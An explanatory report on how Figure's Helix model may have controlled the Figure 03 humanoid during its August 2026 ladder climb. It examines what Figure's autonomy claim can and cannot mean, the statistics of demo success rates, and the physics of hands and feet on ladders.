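# How Figure's Helix model controls Figure 03 during the August 2026 ladder climb

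## The robot, the climb and the terms needed

Figure 03 is a humanoid robot made by the Californian company Figure. On 1 August 2026, Brett Adcock, the company's founder and chief executive, posted a video of the robot climbing a short ladder and called the climb fully autonomous. Figure has not explained how it controlled the robot. Nine days later, it had published neither success rates nor a technical breakdown, according to TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026). Humanoid Guide's *Figure 03 demonstrates autonomous ladder climbing in video* also noted that Figure had not disclosed the control stack, the set of programs that turn sensor readings into movement.

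Adcock founded Figure in 2022, and investors last valued it at $39 billion, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Figure 03 is the company's third robot and the first it designed for volume production. Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026) reported that by early November 2026 the company had built its 1,000th unit and finished designing a successor, Figure 04. Helix, Figure's family of neural networks, controls Figure 03. Helix 02, from January 2026, was the latest named release at the time of the climb. It has three layers, from language at the top to balance at the bottom.

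### Figure 03's body and sensors

Figure lists the robot at 5 feet 8 inches (1.73 m) and 61 kg, with a payload of 20 kg, a speed of 1.2 metres per second and a runtime of five hours. The Decoder's launch coverage listed it as slightly smaller, at 1.68 m and 60 kg, but the difference hardly affects the mechanics of climbing. At 61 kg the robot weighs about 600 newtons, which its hands and feet have to share on a ladder. The payload figure applies to objects the robot carries, and the specifications do not include how much of the robot's own weight one hand can hold.

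They do not include a joint count either. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, Helix 02 sends commands to the legs, torso, head, arms, wrists and individual fingers, so it controls every limb a climber needs. The nearest published number is for the first Helix model, which ran on an earlier robot and, R&D World reported, controlled up to 35 degrees of freedom in the upper body alone. (A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint can move. An elbow that only bends has one, and a shoulder has three.) Figure also wrote that it had made over 9,000 actuators, the geared motors that drive the joints, by the time it had delivered over 350 robots. That is about 26 per robot, but some of the actuators may have been spares, and the count may leave out small motors in the hands. Neither number should be used as a joint count.

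Figure 03 has 9% less mass than its predecessor, Figure 02, and its actuators can move twice as fast and deliver more torque for their weight, according to Figure's announcement of the robot. Figure said the faster actuators help the robot pick and place items more quickly. Torque probably matters more on a ladder, because a climber lifts its whole body at every step. The robot's five-fingered hands have softer fingertips than before, which spread over more of whatever they touch and so hold it more steadily.

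Helix 02 receives four kinds of sensor input on this body:

- Head cameras. Each has twice the frame rate of the previous design, a quarter of the latency (the delay before an image is ready for use) and a 60% wider field of view. Figure has published these ratios without the absolute values behind them.
- A wide-angle camera in each palm, for moments when the hand or some other object blocks the view from the head. Figure's own example is reaching into a cabinet.
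- A touch sensor in each fingertip, which detects a force as small as the weight of three grams, roughly a paperclip.
- Readings from the joints and the body's own motion.

The list includes no touch sensor on the soles of the feet. Figure designed all of this for kitchens, laundry and parts bins before the ladder climb.

### How such a robot learns to move

In robotics, a *policy* is a trained network that maps sensor readings to motor commands. If the body is tipping forward over bent ankles, a walking policy might increase the torque at the ankles and lengthen the next step, then take new readings an instant later and compute a new response. Engineers call it *whole-body control* when a single policy commands the legs, torso and arms together. The older approach uses separate programs for walking and reaching, and the robot stops between them.

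*Proprioception* is the robot's sense of its own joint positions, speeds and body motion. The same sense lets a person touch their nose with their eyes shut. A robot can use it to register that its right elbow is at ninety degrees, but not to detect whether there is a rung in front of its hand. Until shortly before the ladder video, Helix's balance layer worked from proprioception alone, and Figure described it as blind to the world in front of it. The company then added a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, computed from the head cameras' images. This arrangement is usually called *perception-conditioned control*.

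Engineers can train a policy by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. The policy acts, a formula scores the result with a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a climbing policy, the formula could add points for each rung gained and deduct them for each slip. Most of the practice happens in a simulator, where falls do no damage. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes thousands of simulated Figure 02 robots practising in parallel, producing years' worth of walking data in a few hours. The reward was based on how well the robots kept to the commanded speed, how much power they used and how well they withstood pushes and uneven ground.

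That kind of reward does not specify how the robot should move, so a policy may learn an ugly shuffle that happens to score well. In 2025, Figure addressed this by adding a reward for resembling recorded human walking, with its heel strikes, toe-offs and swinging arms. *Motion tracking* extends this idea by training a policy to reproduce recorded human movements while keeping the robot balanced. For example, given a recording of a person stepping onto a box, software first fits the recorded joint angles to the robot's proportions. The simulated robot then receives more reward the closer it stays to those angles without falling over. For Helix 02, Figure relied on tracking a large collection of human movement recordings, so its engineers did not have to write separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching.

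Any simulator gets the real machine slightly wrong. Figure said in 2025 that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on simulated robots. In *domain randomization*, the standard defence, engineers vary the physics, terrain and sensor noise between simulated robots so that the policy cannot depend on any one set of conditions. One robot may walk on a slippery floor, another may have a weak knee motor, and a third may be pushed in the back. If the real robot is within that range of variation, the policy has in effect already trained on it. For its walking controller, Figure also ran a feedback loop on the real robot about a thousand times a second, which corrected the torque at each joint for differences between the simulated and real motors.

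*Zero-shot transfer* means using a policy in a new setting with no further training there. Figure showed ten Figure 02 robots walking with the same network, which was trained in simulation and not adjusted for any of them. The new setting can also be a new place rather than a move from simulation to a real robot. In September, Adcock (2026) described "zero-shot work" with a later model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes that were new to the model.

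*Teleoperation* is control of the robot by a person at a distance. An operator might wear a headset and move their own arms, which the robot's arms then copy. The operator can also steer only the hands while a learned policy keeps the robot upright, so a robot that balances smoothly on film may still be teleoperated.

### Ladders and their dimensions

A ladder's *inclination* is its angle from the horizontal. *Rung spacing* is the distance between the centres of adjacent rungs, *rung depth* is the front-to-back size of the surface under the foot, and *width* is the clear distance from side to side. Figure has not disclosed the test conditions for the climb, and TechRepublic described the ladder only as short, so this report takes typical values from official standards.

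This report refers to three kinds of ladder, all regulated by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). A leaning ladder is a portable ladder that rests against a wall. OSHA's *Ladders*, the rule for construction work, requires its foot to be about a quarter of the working length from the wall, where working length is the distance along the ladder from the foot to the top support. The inclination θ therefore satisfies cos θ = 1/4, which gives θ ≈ 75.5°. The rule also requires manufacturers to load-test these ladders at that angle. A vertical fixed ladder is bolted to a structure at 90°, the steepest pitch the rule allows. A ship's ladder is more like a very steep staircase, with flat treads, open gaps between them and side rails, and it slopes at 50° to 70°. OSHA calls it a "ship stair", and J. J. Keller's *Walking Working Surfaces* also gives the name "ship ladder".

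The dimensions in the table come from the construction rule, from OSHA's *Ladders* (2018), which covers general industry, and from *Stairways* in the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations. The table includes ordinary stairs for comparison.

| | Inclination | Spacing of rungs or treads | Depth under the foot | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard stairs | 30–50° | at most 24 cm | at least 24 cm | at least 56 cm |
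| Ship's ladder | 50–70° | 17–30 cm | at least 10 cm | at least 46 cm |
| Leaning ladder | about 75.5° | 25–36 cm | no minimum | at least 29 cm |
| Vertical fixed ladder | 90° | 25–36 cm | no minimum | at least 41 cm |

The depth column changes most from top to bottom. A stair tread supports most of the foot, and a ship's ladder tread supports the front of it. A round rung is usually only a few centimetres thick, so the foot rests on nearly a line.

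The position of the next rung depends on the ladder's inclination, θ, and the rung spacing along the rails, s. The next rung is s sin θ higher and s cos θ further forward. With a spacing of 30 cm, the climber moves 29 cm up and 7.5 cm forward at each step on a leaning ladder, and 30 cm straight up on a vertical one. The permitted spacing is 25 to 36 cm, so a robot 1.73 m tall must repeatedly raise a foot by between a seventh and a fifth of its height.

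OSHA requires 18 cm of free space behind the rungs of a fixed ladder, which limits how far a foot can push through, and normally 76 cm on the climbing side for the body. Each rung must carry at least 114 kg at its middle, nearly twice the mass of Figure 03, so a sound fixed ladder should bear the robot easily. Workers must also face the ladder and keep at least one hand gripping it as they go up or down. This rule is for people, but it describes the ordinary technique, which can be compared with a robot's.

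### What "autonomous" can mean

Adcock used the word to describe the climb in his post but didn't define it. It can be used to make at least four separate claims, and a demonstration can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

In its most modest sense, "autonomous" means that no remote operator moved the robot. Figure ordinarily uses the word this way. It described its Helix 02 videos as "fully autonomous, not teleoperated", and when Figure 03 was new, The Decoder quoted Adcock as saying that "nothing in this film is teleoperated". Before the balance layer had camera input, Figure's robots needed hand-tuned mode switches and an operator's help to manage stairs. A person who presses a button to switch the robot from walking to climbing does not move its limbs, but does make a decision that a more autonomous machine would make for itself. Figure has since ruled out such adjustments for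 its stair climbing. A video cannot show whether an operator was involved, because the operator could be in another room.

Another claim is that the motion followed no script. A script is a fixed sequence of joint positions that a robot can replay without an operator. A robot replaying one might climb well but fail if somebody moved the ladder five centimetres to the left, so moving the ladder is the simplest test for a script. Figure states in general terms that Helix lets the robot perform tasks "without following a script", and TechRepublic attributed to the company the more specific claim that the ladder climb used neither remote control nor a scripted sequence. A motion-tracking policy is harder to classify, because it follows a recorded climb but corrects its balance from moment to moment. Whether that counts as scripted depends on how far it can depart from the recording, for instance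 by reaching for a rung higher than the recorded one.

A robot may also climb without a prior map, meaning that nobody gave it the ladder's position and dimensions beforehand. Engineers could instead measure the inclination and rung spacing, enter them into the program and mark a starting spot on the floor. The robot could then climb without an operator, and its policy could still react to small slips, but it would not have found the ladder for itself. Camera input makes climbing without a map possible, but it does not show that the robot did so in a particular run. A better test would be a ladder of unknown dimensions in a place the robot had never been.

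The strongest claim is that the robot had no task-specific training, meaning it had never practised climbing a ladder, even in simulation. This is easily confused with zero-shot transfer, in which a policy trained in simulation works in the real world without further training. Figure's stair-climbing policy transferred to real stairs this way, but it had practised on computer-generated staircases first. A policy trained on thousands of simulated ladders could likewise climb a real one without further training, but its engineers would still have trained it to climb ladders. Adcock's September claim that robots did tasks in the 30 homes "without any new training" concerns unfamiliar places, and the robots may have practised those tasks beforehand. Only Figure's training records could show whether the robot had practised climbing ladders.

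## What the video and Figure's statements show

Adcock posted the video on X with one sentence: "F.03 can now climb a ladder, fully autonomous." Only "fully autonomous" concerns how Figure controlled the robot. The word "can" implies that the robot will usually manage a ladder, which a video of one successful climb can't show on its own.

Humanoid Guide reported that Adcock, in a separate post, called wheeled robots "an utter dead end". A ladder suits that argument because wheels are useless on rungs, so he probably had a commercial as well as a technical reason to show the climb. Humanoid Guide thought the clip did not settle the choice between legs and wheels for industrial work.

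### What the robot does in the clip

Press descriptions of the video are short. TechRepublic described the robot gripping and climbing the ladder slowly and with control, and Humanoid Guide wrote that it went up without visible human assistance. Geekweek's Polish article of 4 August, *Przełom w robotyce. Robot humanoidalny wspina się po drabinie*, includes a press picture from Figure of a black Figure 03 standing in front of a metal structure that resembles an industrial ladder. Geekweek's writer thought the robot climbed quite gracefully and without trouble, and called the climb a first in robotics, although other teams' humanoids had climbed ladders before.

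The descriptions show that the robot used its hands, but not how steep the ladder was. An industrial ladder may be vertical, or it may slope like a ship's ladder, where the feet can carry most of the weight.

None of the three articles describes how the robot approached the ladder or the order in which it moved its hands and feet, and none gives the number of rungs or the length of the clip. The approach matters because a clip that showed the robot walking up from several metres away and adjusting its feet before taking hold, rather than starting with its hands already on a rung, would be some evidence that it used its cameras to find the ladder. The order matters because a robot that moves a hand and a foot together has only two limbs holding it, instead of the three it has when it moves one limb at a time.

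The articles also do not mention whether the robot wore a tether or whether the video contains cuts. A tight tether could carry part of the robot's 600 newtons of weight, while a slack one would catch a fall without helping it climb. A cut could join the bottom of one attempt to the top of another. The slow pace is consistent with either a policy or a replayed script, because it gives a policy more time to correct each grip and step, and engineers replaying a script would probably choose it too.

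The phrase "without visible human assistance" means that nobody on screen held the robot or steered it by hand, but the robot could still have been teleoperated.

### Where each claim came from

"Fully autonomous" is Adcock's own phrase, but the other claims about control reached the public through journalists. TechRepublic reported that, according to Figure, the robot used Helix and was neither remotely controlled nor scripted. The article did not quote Figure on these points or name a document or spokesperson. Figure may have made a statement about the climb, or the writer may have combined Adcock's post with Figure's general description of Helix, which already included the claim about scripting.

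Geekweek also named Helix, but it attributed to Figure only the general claim that the model lets the robot move through unpredictable and changing surroundings. The website Mechafeed went further, reporting second-hand that the robot climbed without teleoperation or a pre-mapped path. If the detail about the path is accurate, it would mean that the robot located the rungs itself.

Humanoid Guide's statement that Figure had not disclosed the control stack does not necessarily contradict TechRepublic's. Helix is Figure's name for a whole family of networks, so knowing that the robot used Helix does not identify which network controlled the climb. Figure could have used its general balance network, a separate policy trained only for ladders, or an early version of Helix 2.5, which it announced less than seven weeks later, and it could have described any of these as Helix.

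Humanoid Guide and TechRepublic both connected the climb with the April update that gave Helix's balance layer camera input, and included ladders in the terrain the update was supposed to help with. In its announcement of the update, Figure listed stairs, ramps and uneven terrain. It used the word "ladders" only in "fallback ladders", a term for software that lowers a robot's performance in stages after a fault. The connection is plausible, but Figure did not make it in the announcement.

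The three articles are also not three independent accounts. Humanoid Guide based its article on a report by the news site Interesting Engineering, and TechRepublic reprinted its article from a sister publication, eWeek. All three repeated the production figures from Figure's April announcement. The writers had a short video and a one-sentence post, and they seem to have taken the background from months-old company material. According to Humanoid Guide, nobody had independently verified the demonstration.

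### What Figure has not disclosed

Most of the missing information is of a kind that a robotics paper would normally include:

- The number of attempts. The video might show the first attempt or the fortieth.
- The success rate, and what happened when the robot failed. Stopping halfway up is a much less serious failure than falling off.
- The ladder's dimensions and inclination, whether someone had fixed it in place, and whether the robot has climbed any other ladder.
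- Earlier practice, whether on this ladder, on a simulated copy of it or on many different ones.
- Safety measures, such as a line, mats or a person with an emergency stop, and how the robot responds if a hand slips.
- The version of Helix, and whether the same network handled both the walk to the ladder and the climb. Figure has also not said who or what gave the command to start.
- The limits of the ability. Humanoid Guide noted the lack of information on speed, payload and power use, and TechRepublic added carrying equipment and working in poor weather. The reports also describe only the way up. Coming down is a separate task, in which the robot's own body may hide the next rung from its head cameras.

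Figure's later announcements covered other tasks, and one gave more of this information about another stunt. *F.02 Decommission* (2026), published on 30 September, describes how the company disposed of its older Figure 02 robots by having them jump into molten steel. The team had robots practise by jumping from the second floor of a building at the company's San Jose campus onto large airbags. It used stunt artists' movements as a reference and trained a new AI model in simulation. At the foundry in Finland, the team had 24 hours and six melts to succeed.

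The article is publicity, not a technical paper, but it covers the training method, the rehearsals and the number of chances. It is also evidence that Figure will train a new model for a single stunt. The company may have done the same for the ladder climb, where a fall could wreck a working robot, but the jump involved a different machine and movement.

### How much one successful climb can prove

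The video is good evidence that Figure 03's body can make the climb. Unless a tether helped, its motors were strong enough, its hands could hold on and its limbs could reach far enough to climb this ladder. The video does not establish how reliably the robot can repeat the climb.

If the robot has a probability *p* of completing any one climb, and one attempt does not affect the next, the probability of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. The 95% lower bound on *p* is the value at which *n* straight successes would happen only 5% of the time. Solving *p*ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

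| Successes in a row, with no failures | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One success in one trial therefore gives a lower bound of 5% on the robot's success rate. A robot that failed 19 times out of 20 would have a 5% chance of succeeding on its only attempt. To support a claim of 95% reliability, Figure would need 59 successful climbs in a row. Even then, the robot might fail one climb in 20, which is far too often for a machine that works above people.

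These bounds assume that the company decided to publish the result before knowing what it would be. Companies usually choose their best footage, which weakens the evidence considerably. If the robot makes *N* attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 95% chance in 59. If a viewer knows only that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded, the lower bound falls from 5% to about 0.26%. Figure has not disclosed *N*, so the clip alone does not support any useful bound.

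The robot's true success rate could still be high. The calculation uses only the outcome of the climb, and there are other reasons to expect a better rate. Figure 03 is expensive, so engineers would probably not put one on a ladder many times if it fell from most of them. They would more likely wait until the policy succeeded reliably in simulation. This is only a reasonable guess about how a robotics company works, and the success rate could still be anywhere from modest to excellent.

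The ladder's short length matters partly because each added rung creates more chances to fail. Each time a hand or foot moves to a new rung, it has to land in the right place and hold. If each of the four limbs moves once per rung, a five-rung ladder requires 20 such contacts. If each contact succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ends the climb, the probability of reaching the top is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With ten rungs and 40 contacts, it falls to about 67%. To complete 95% of five-rung climbs, the robot would need each contact to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

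Two of the assumptions in this calculation may be wrong, and they err in different directions. A missed grip need not end the climb, because the other limbs may hold the robot while it tries again. If the robot notices and repairs half of its bad contacts, the effective success rate rises to 99.5% per contact and about 90% for the whole climb of 20 contacts. Failures may also share a cause. If the robot misjudges the rung spacing by three centimetres, every contact on that ladder becomes riskier, so a policy with an excellent average could fail repeatedly on one ladder. Trials on several different ladders would be needed to detect this, even after a hundred climbs of the same one.

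### The Helix 2.5 trials and the dispute over staging

On 17 September 2026, Figure published success rates for a different test, in which it ran its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report. Adcock also posted four hours of footage and a link to a detailed write-up.

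The three tasks were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, another Chinese report, describes strict scoring. To pass the tidying task, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. It had to fold a towel completely and put it in the basket. When making the bed, it had to pull the pillows and the corners of the quilt into the top third of the bed and leave the bedding flat. Partly finished tasks earned no credit, and a trial failed if a person intervened even once for safety. Figure also used one fixed version of the model for each task, so its engineers could not adjust the network after a bad result.

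Figure set aside the test toys, towels and bedding beforehand. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that none had appeared in the training data for the three tasks. Every trial began from a different arrangement. 凤凰网 described the evaluation as blind.

With 420 trials, the same kind of 95% lower bound is about 52%, close to the measured rate. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because each home had 14 trials on average, and several failures in one home might share a cause, such as an unusually low bed. Figure also ran the evaluation itself, and Modern Robotics & A.I. pointed out that nobody had independently tested any of the company's home demonstrations. Even so, the results show that the robot failed in nearly half of its trials, which readers could not learn from a selection of its successes.

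A video that shows only successes can mislead. For comparison, Figure tested a network with the same design and task data, but without the earlier training on Index, the company's large collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. This network succeeded only 9% of the time. At that rate, 420 trials would produce about 38 successes, enough for a long and impressive video even though the robot failed in 91% of trials.

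Adcock's phrase "without any new training" about Helix 2.5 was accurate for the homes and the objects, but 华尔街见闻 explained that Figure had adapted the model to all three household tasks with data from other places. The ladder climb is described only in a post, so "fully autonomous" may come with similar conditions that Figure has not stated. The household results can't be used to estimate the robot's reliability on a ladder, because a robot that drops a towel can pick it up and start again, and none of the three tasks required it to support its weight with its hands.

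On 18 November, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid called Optimus, said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged. He gave the example of a robot that could no longer find an apple after its table had moved. Five days later, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., Adcock posted a 41-second clip of a Figure 03 picking up an apple and finding it again after a person moved the table. He called it "zero shot and fully autonomous". The clip shows a robot handling the situation Musk described, but like Figure's other videos, it shows a success that the company chose to publish.

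## Why ladders are harder than stairs or flat ground

A robot can put its whole foot down almost anywhere on a floor. On a ladder, it can put down only part of each foot, at fixed intervals, and it also has to hold on if the ladder is steep. The table compares a floor, a staircase and a ladder with rungs. A ship's ladder has deeper treads than a rung ladder, so it falls between the staircase and the rung ladder.

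| | Flat ground | Stairs | Ladder with rungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area for each foot | The whole sole | Most or all of the sole | A strip a few centimetres deep |
| Use of the hands | None | Optional, on a handrail | Necessary for balance if the ladder is steep |
| Room to correct a misstep | A step in any direction | A step onto a nearby tread, or sideways along the same one | Another rung, 25–36 cm up or down |
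| Consequence of a fall | A drop from standing height | A tumble over hard edges, perhaps down the whole flight | A drop from standing height plus the height climbed |

The small foot area matters because a standing robot corrects many small errors with its ankles. If it starts to tip forward, it presses down harder with its toes. This moves the centre of pressure, the point where the ground's upward force effectively acts, towards the toes, and the force tips the body back. With a sole 25 cm long (an assumed figure), the centre of pressure can move 12.5 cm either way from the middle, which gives a robot weighing 600 newtons a correcting torque of up to 75 newton-metres. On a rung 3 cm deep, it can move only 1.5 cm either way, and the maximum torque falls to 9 newton-metres, so the arms have to do most of the correcting.

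Falls from ladders are also worse. *Ladder Safety* (Jensen and Holland, 2020) cites US figures showing that 836 of the 3,723 workers who died in falls to a lower level from 2011 to 2016 fell from ladders. If a robot of Figure 03's mass toppled over on a floor, its centre of mass might drop 75 cm, and the robot might hit the ground with about 450 joules of energy. If it fell with its feet 1.5 m up a ladder, it would hit the ground with about three times as much.

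### The support polygon

The usual test of balance on level ground uses the *support polygon*. *Locomotion Beyond Feet* (Yang, Hu and colleagues) defines it as the convex hull of the patches where the body touches the ground, which is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. A motionless body can balance only if its centre of mass is above this shape. With both feet down, the polygon includes the soles and the space between them. When one foot lifts, it shrinks to the other sole.

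A walking robot also has to account for its own acceleration, so engineers often replace the centre of mass in this test with the *zero-tilting moment point*. On a floor, this is the point where the ground's push doesn't tend to tip the robot over. If it stays inside the polygon, the feet can stay flat, although they may still slide. The method works almost as well on stairs, because every tread is level and the feet can support the body with nearly vertical forces.

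The method fails on a vertical ladder because it doesn't account for the climber pulling with their hands. Seen from above, the rungs line up, so the support polygon is a strip no deeper than one rung. The climber's centre of mass is perhaps 30 cm behind that strip, so by this test the climber should already be falling backwards. People stay on without difficulty because their hands pull them towards the ladder.

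*ZMP support areas for multi-contact mobility under frictional constraints* (Caron, Pham and Nakamura, 2015) explains that once a robot touches surfaces that are not in one plane, the convex hull of its contact points has no established connection with stability. Earlier attempts to extend the hull to such cases also assumed unlimited friction, so a posture could count as stable even if a foot would slide off.

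The more general test is whether any set of contact forces can hold the body still. The forces must balance the robot's weight and leave no net turning effect, and each contact must be able to supply its share. The roboticists Bretl and Lall showed that these conditions also produce a polygon, which *Multi-contact Walking Pattern Generation based on Model Preview Control* (2016) calls the static-equilibrium polygon. The body can stay still if and only if its centre of mass is above or below this region. If the hands have a firm grip on a vertical ladder, the region extends behind the feet, over empty air.

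The humanoid HRP-2 has a built-in walking stabilizer that assumes all the robot's contacts are in one plane. Vaillant, Kheddar and colleagues had to switch it off before the robot could climb a ladder (*Vertical Ladder Climbing by the HRP-2 Humanoid Robot*, 2014).

### Contact forces and friction

The force at a contact has a normal part, which presses the surfaces together, and a tangential part, which acts along them. In the standard model of dry friction, the contact holds if the tangential force is at most μ times the normal force, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5, a foot that presses down with 300 N can resist 150 N of sideways force before it slides. The permitted forces form a cone around the normal direction, and a higher μ makes the cone wider.

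*Foot-body coupling angle is a strong kinematic predictor of friction requirements* (Griffin, Williams and colleagues, 2025) measured how much friction people need on a ladder. The researchers asked 21 people to climb down quickly, with the ladder at 75° and at 90°, over a rung mounted on a force sensor. The climbers needed an average friction coefficient of 0.25, and generally needed more at 90° than at 75°.

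They also found that the angle of the foot has a large effect. A foot can pitch up or down around a narrow rung, so the direction in which it can slide depends on the angle of the sole, rather than on the surface as it does on a floor. In their statistical model, a 10° change in the foot's pitch changed the required coefficient by 0.135, more than half the average. A robot can therefore put its foot on the right part of the rung and still slip because its ankle is at the wrong angle.

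### How hard the hands have to pull

A simple example shows how the ladder's inclination changes what the hands have to do. Suppose a robot is standing still on a ladder inclined at θ. Its centre of mass is a distance *s* up the ladder from its feet and a distance *d* out from the ladder. Its hands are a distance *h* up the ladder from its feet.

Gravity acts straight down through the centre of mass, which is a horizontal distance of *d* sin θ − *s* cos θ behind the feet. The robot's weight, *mg*, therefore tends to tip it backwards around its feet with a torque of *mg*(*d* sin θ − *s* cos θ). The hands resist with a force *F*, perpendicular to the ladder, at a distance *h* from the feet. When the two torques balance:

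*F* = *mg*(*d* sin θ − *s* cos θ)/*h*

Figure 03's mass is 61 kg. The other values, *s* = 0.9 m, *d* = 0.3 m and *h* = 1.2 m, are assumptions for a robot of its size. The force is the total for both hands.

| Inclination | Force at the hands |
|---|---|
| 90° | 150 N, pulling |
| 80° | 69 N, pulling |
| 75° | 28 N, pulling |
| 71.6° | none |
| 65.5° | 50 N, pushing |

The force changes direction near 72°, where tan θ = *s*/*d* and the centre of mass is directly above the feet. On a steeper ladder the robot has to hold on or it will fall backwards. On a shallower one it leans on the ladder and could support itself with an open palm or a closed fist. The last row uses the inclination of the ladder in *LadderMan* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which recorded a person climbing to provide a reference movement for training a humanoid.

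The crossover also depends on posture. If the robot keeps its centre of mass 40 cm from the ladder instead of 30 cm, it has to pull on any ladder steeper than about 66°. At 20 cm, it can still push on ladders as steep as about 77°. On a vertical ladder, every extra 10 cm adds 50 N to the pull, so a climber with bulky knees or a large chest has to hold on harder.

Figure has not disclosed its ladder's inclination, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether the robot's hands were pulling or pushing. According to Vaillant and colleagues, a team called SCHAFT had a humanoid climb a 60° ladder with 10 cm rungs without using its arms at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition for disaster-response robots. A robot could not do that on a vertical ladder. Zhao and colleagues, whose tests stopped at 75°, expect vertical ladders to require larger contact forces and leave smaller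 margins for error.

Measurements of people broadly agree with the example. Armstrong, Ashton-Miller and colleagues (2008), in *Development of Design Interventions for Preventing Falls from Fixed Ladders*, recorded the forces as 12 people climbed a ladder with sensors in its rungs and rails. The peak force averaged 94–100% of body weight at each foot and 28–39% at each hand. The 150 N in the example is 25% of the robot's weight. The human hand forces are higher, even though each is for a single hand, partly because the climbers also used their hands to lift, slow and speed up their bodies.

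The example predicts the effect of a small tilt less well. Going from 90° to 80° should more than halve the pull, but the mean peak hand force fell only from 32% to 28% of body weight when the climbers held the side rails, and it did not fall at all when they held the rungs. The formula gives the steady pull that keeps a motionless body on the ladder, but a robot's hands and motors also have to withstand the peaks. TechRepublic described Figure 03's climb as slow, and a slow climb would keep the peaks closer to the steady pull.

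*Robust Ladder Climbing with a Quadrupedal Robot* (Vogel, Baines and colleagues, 2024) found the same change in simulations of a four-legged robot, whose feet mostly pushed on shallower ladders but needed to both push and pull on steeper ones. Its hind legs did most of the lifting and its forelegs mostly steadied it, much like a person's legs and arms.

If the hands pull the body towards a vertical ladder with 150 N, the feet must push against the ladder with 150 N, or the whole body would accelerate into it. If level soles carry all 600 N of the robot's weight, this requires a friction coefficient of 150/600, or 0.25. That matches the average that Griffin and colleagues measured, but partly by luck, because their climbers were moving and going down. The feet also tend to slide forwards, through the ladder, as they did in the measurements. On a ladder at 75°, the required coefficient falls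 to about 0.05.

### One climbing cycle

To move a hand or foot up, a climber shifts the load from it to the other limbs, releases it, moves it past the rung, places it and loads it again. Each step changes the forces needed at the remaining contacts.

Suppose the robot in the example is on a vertical ladder, with its hands and feet each 10 cm to the left or right of the centre line, and is about to raise its left hand. At first, each hand pulls with 75 N. Once the left hand lets go, the right hand must pull with the full 150 N. Because this pull is off-centre, the left side of the body tends to swing away from the ladder like an opening door. To stop the swing, the right foot, directly below the right hand, must supply the full 150 N push against the ladder. If that foot carries only half the robot's weight, it needs a friction coefficient of about 0.5, twice as high as before. The robot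 can avoid this by first moving its body 10 cm to the right. The right foot then carries all the weight, and the required coefficient returns to 0.25.

The same shift helps when the robot releases a foot. If it lifts its right foot while its centre of mass is still on the centre line, its weight acts 10 cm to the right of the left foot and tips the body sideways. The hands would have to resist with about 50 N along the rung. The robot should also take nearly all the load off a limb before releasing it. Otherwise the other limbs suddenly take on its share of the force, and a grip or foothold may slip.

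To reach the next rung, the toes usually have to come back from under the rung above, rise past it and go forward over the top. As the foot moves, the knee bends towards the ladder and can hit a rung. On Armstrong and colleagues' vertical ladder, people's hips and knees each moved through about 55° in a cycle. If the robot pushes its hips back to make room for its knee, its centre of mass moves away from the ladder, and its hands have to pull harder while one foot is in the air.

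The robot then has to place its foot on a thin rung, and a small error in the measured distance can make it miss. In Williams, Griffin and colleagues' *Kinematics and kinetics of the shoe during unexpected ladder slip events* (2025), people who slipped had the rung under the ball of the foot, about 23% of the way from toe to heel. If the foot lands much shorter than this, only the toes are on the rung, and the ankle needs more torque to stop the heel from dropping.

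Putting weight on a new rung is a particularly risky part of the climbing cycle. Williams and colleagues secretly put a slippery liquid on one rung and recorded 11 slips in 102 climbs, nine of them forwards. On average, the forward slips began 11.5% of the way through the foot's time on the rung, when the foot carried only 38% of body weight. Armstrong and colleagues' climbers kept each foot on a rung for about 1.6 seconds, so at their pace a forward slip would typically begin less than 0.2 seconds after contact.

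People seem to test a foothold before relying on it. As the climbers in Armstrong and colleagues' study went up, the force on each new foothold stayed low for a moment before rising to its peak. The researchers suggest that climbers can feel from the bend in their ankle that the foot is on the rung. If the foot slips after the climber has put weight on it, that weight shifts to the hands. A robot could do the same test by pressing lightly and checking that the foot stays still before stepping up.

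Safety trainers tell people to move one limb at a time so that three are always in contact with the ladder, but people often don't. Jensen and Holland filmed 20 students who hadn't been told which limbs to move. Among those who held the rungs, typically 60–75% of the still frames showed at least three limbs in position, depending on the order in which the students moved their limbs.

Jensen and Holland also describe an earlier study by Hammer and Schmalz, in which climbers on a vertical ladder preferred to move the hand and foot on the same side together. At 50°, they preferred to move one limb at a time, in a diagonal order. The door example may explain this. On a vertical ladder, a hand and foot on the same side can hold the body without letting it swing, but a left hand and a right foot cannot. On a shallow ladder, the hands pull little or not at all, so the swing matters less. This explanation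 is tentative, because another study of a vertical ladder found no clear preference.

### Why the arms and legs must work together

A walking robot can use one program for its legs and another for its arms, because its hands are usually free. If an arm is 2 cm out of place, the robot may miss the cup it is reaching for, but it won't fall over. On a ladder, the hands and feet are all attached to the same rigid object, so when the knees straighten and the shoulders rise, the elbows must bend or straighten by the right amount at the same time.

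If the arms and legs don't move in coordination, they push and pull against each other. Suppose the legs raise the body 2 cm more than the arm program allows for, and the arms resist with 10 N per millimetre of mismatch. This adds 200 N to the force at the hands, more than the whole steady pull on a vertical ladder. That extra force could open a grip or lift a foot off its rung, even if the leg and arm programs each worked correctly on their own.

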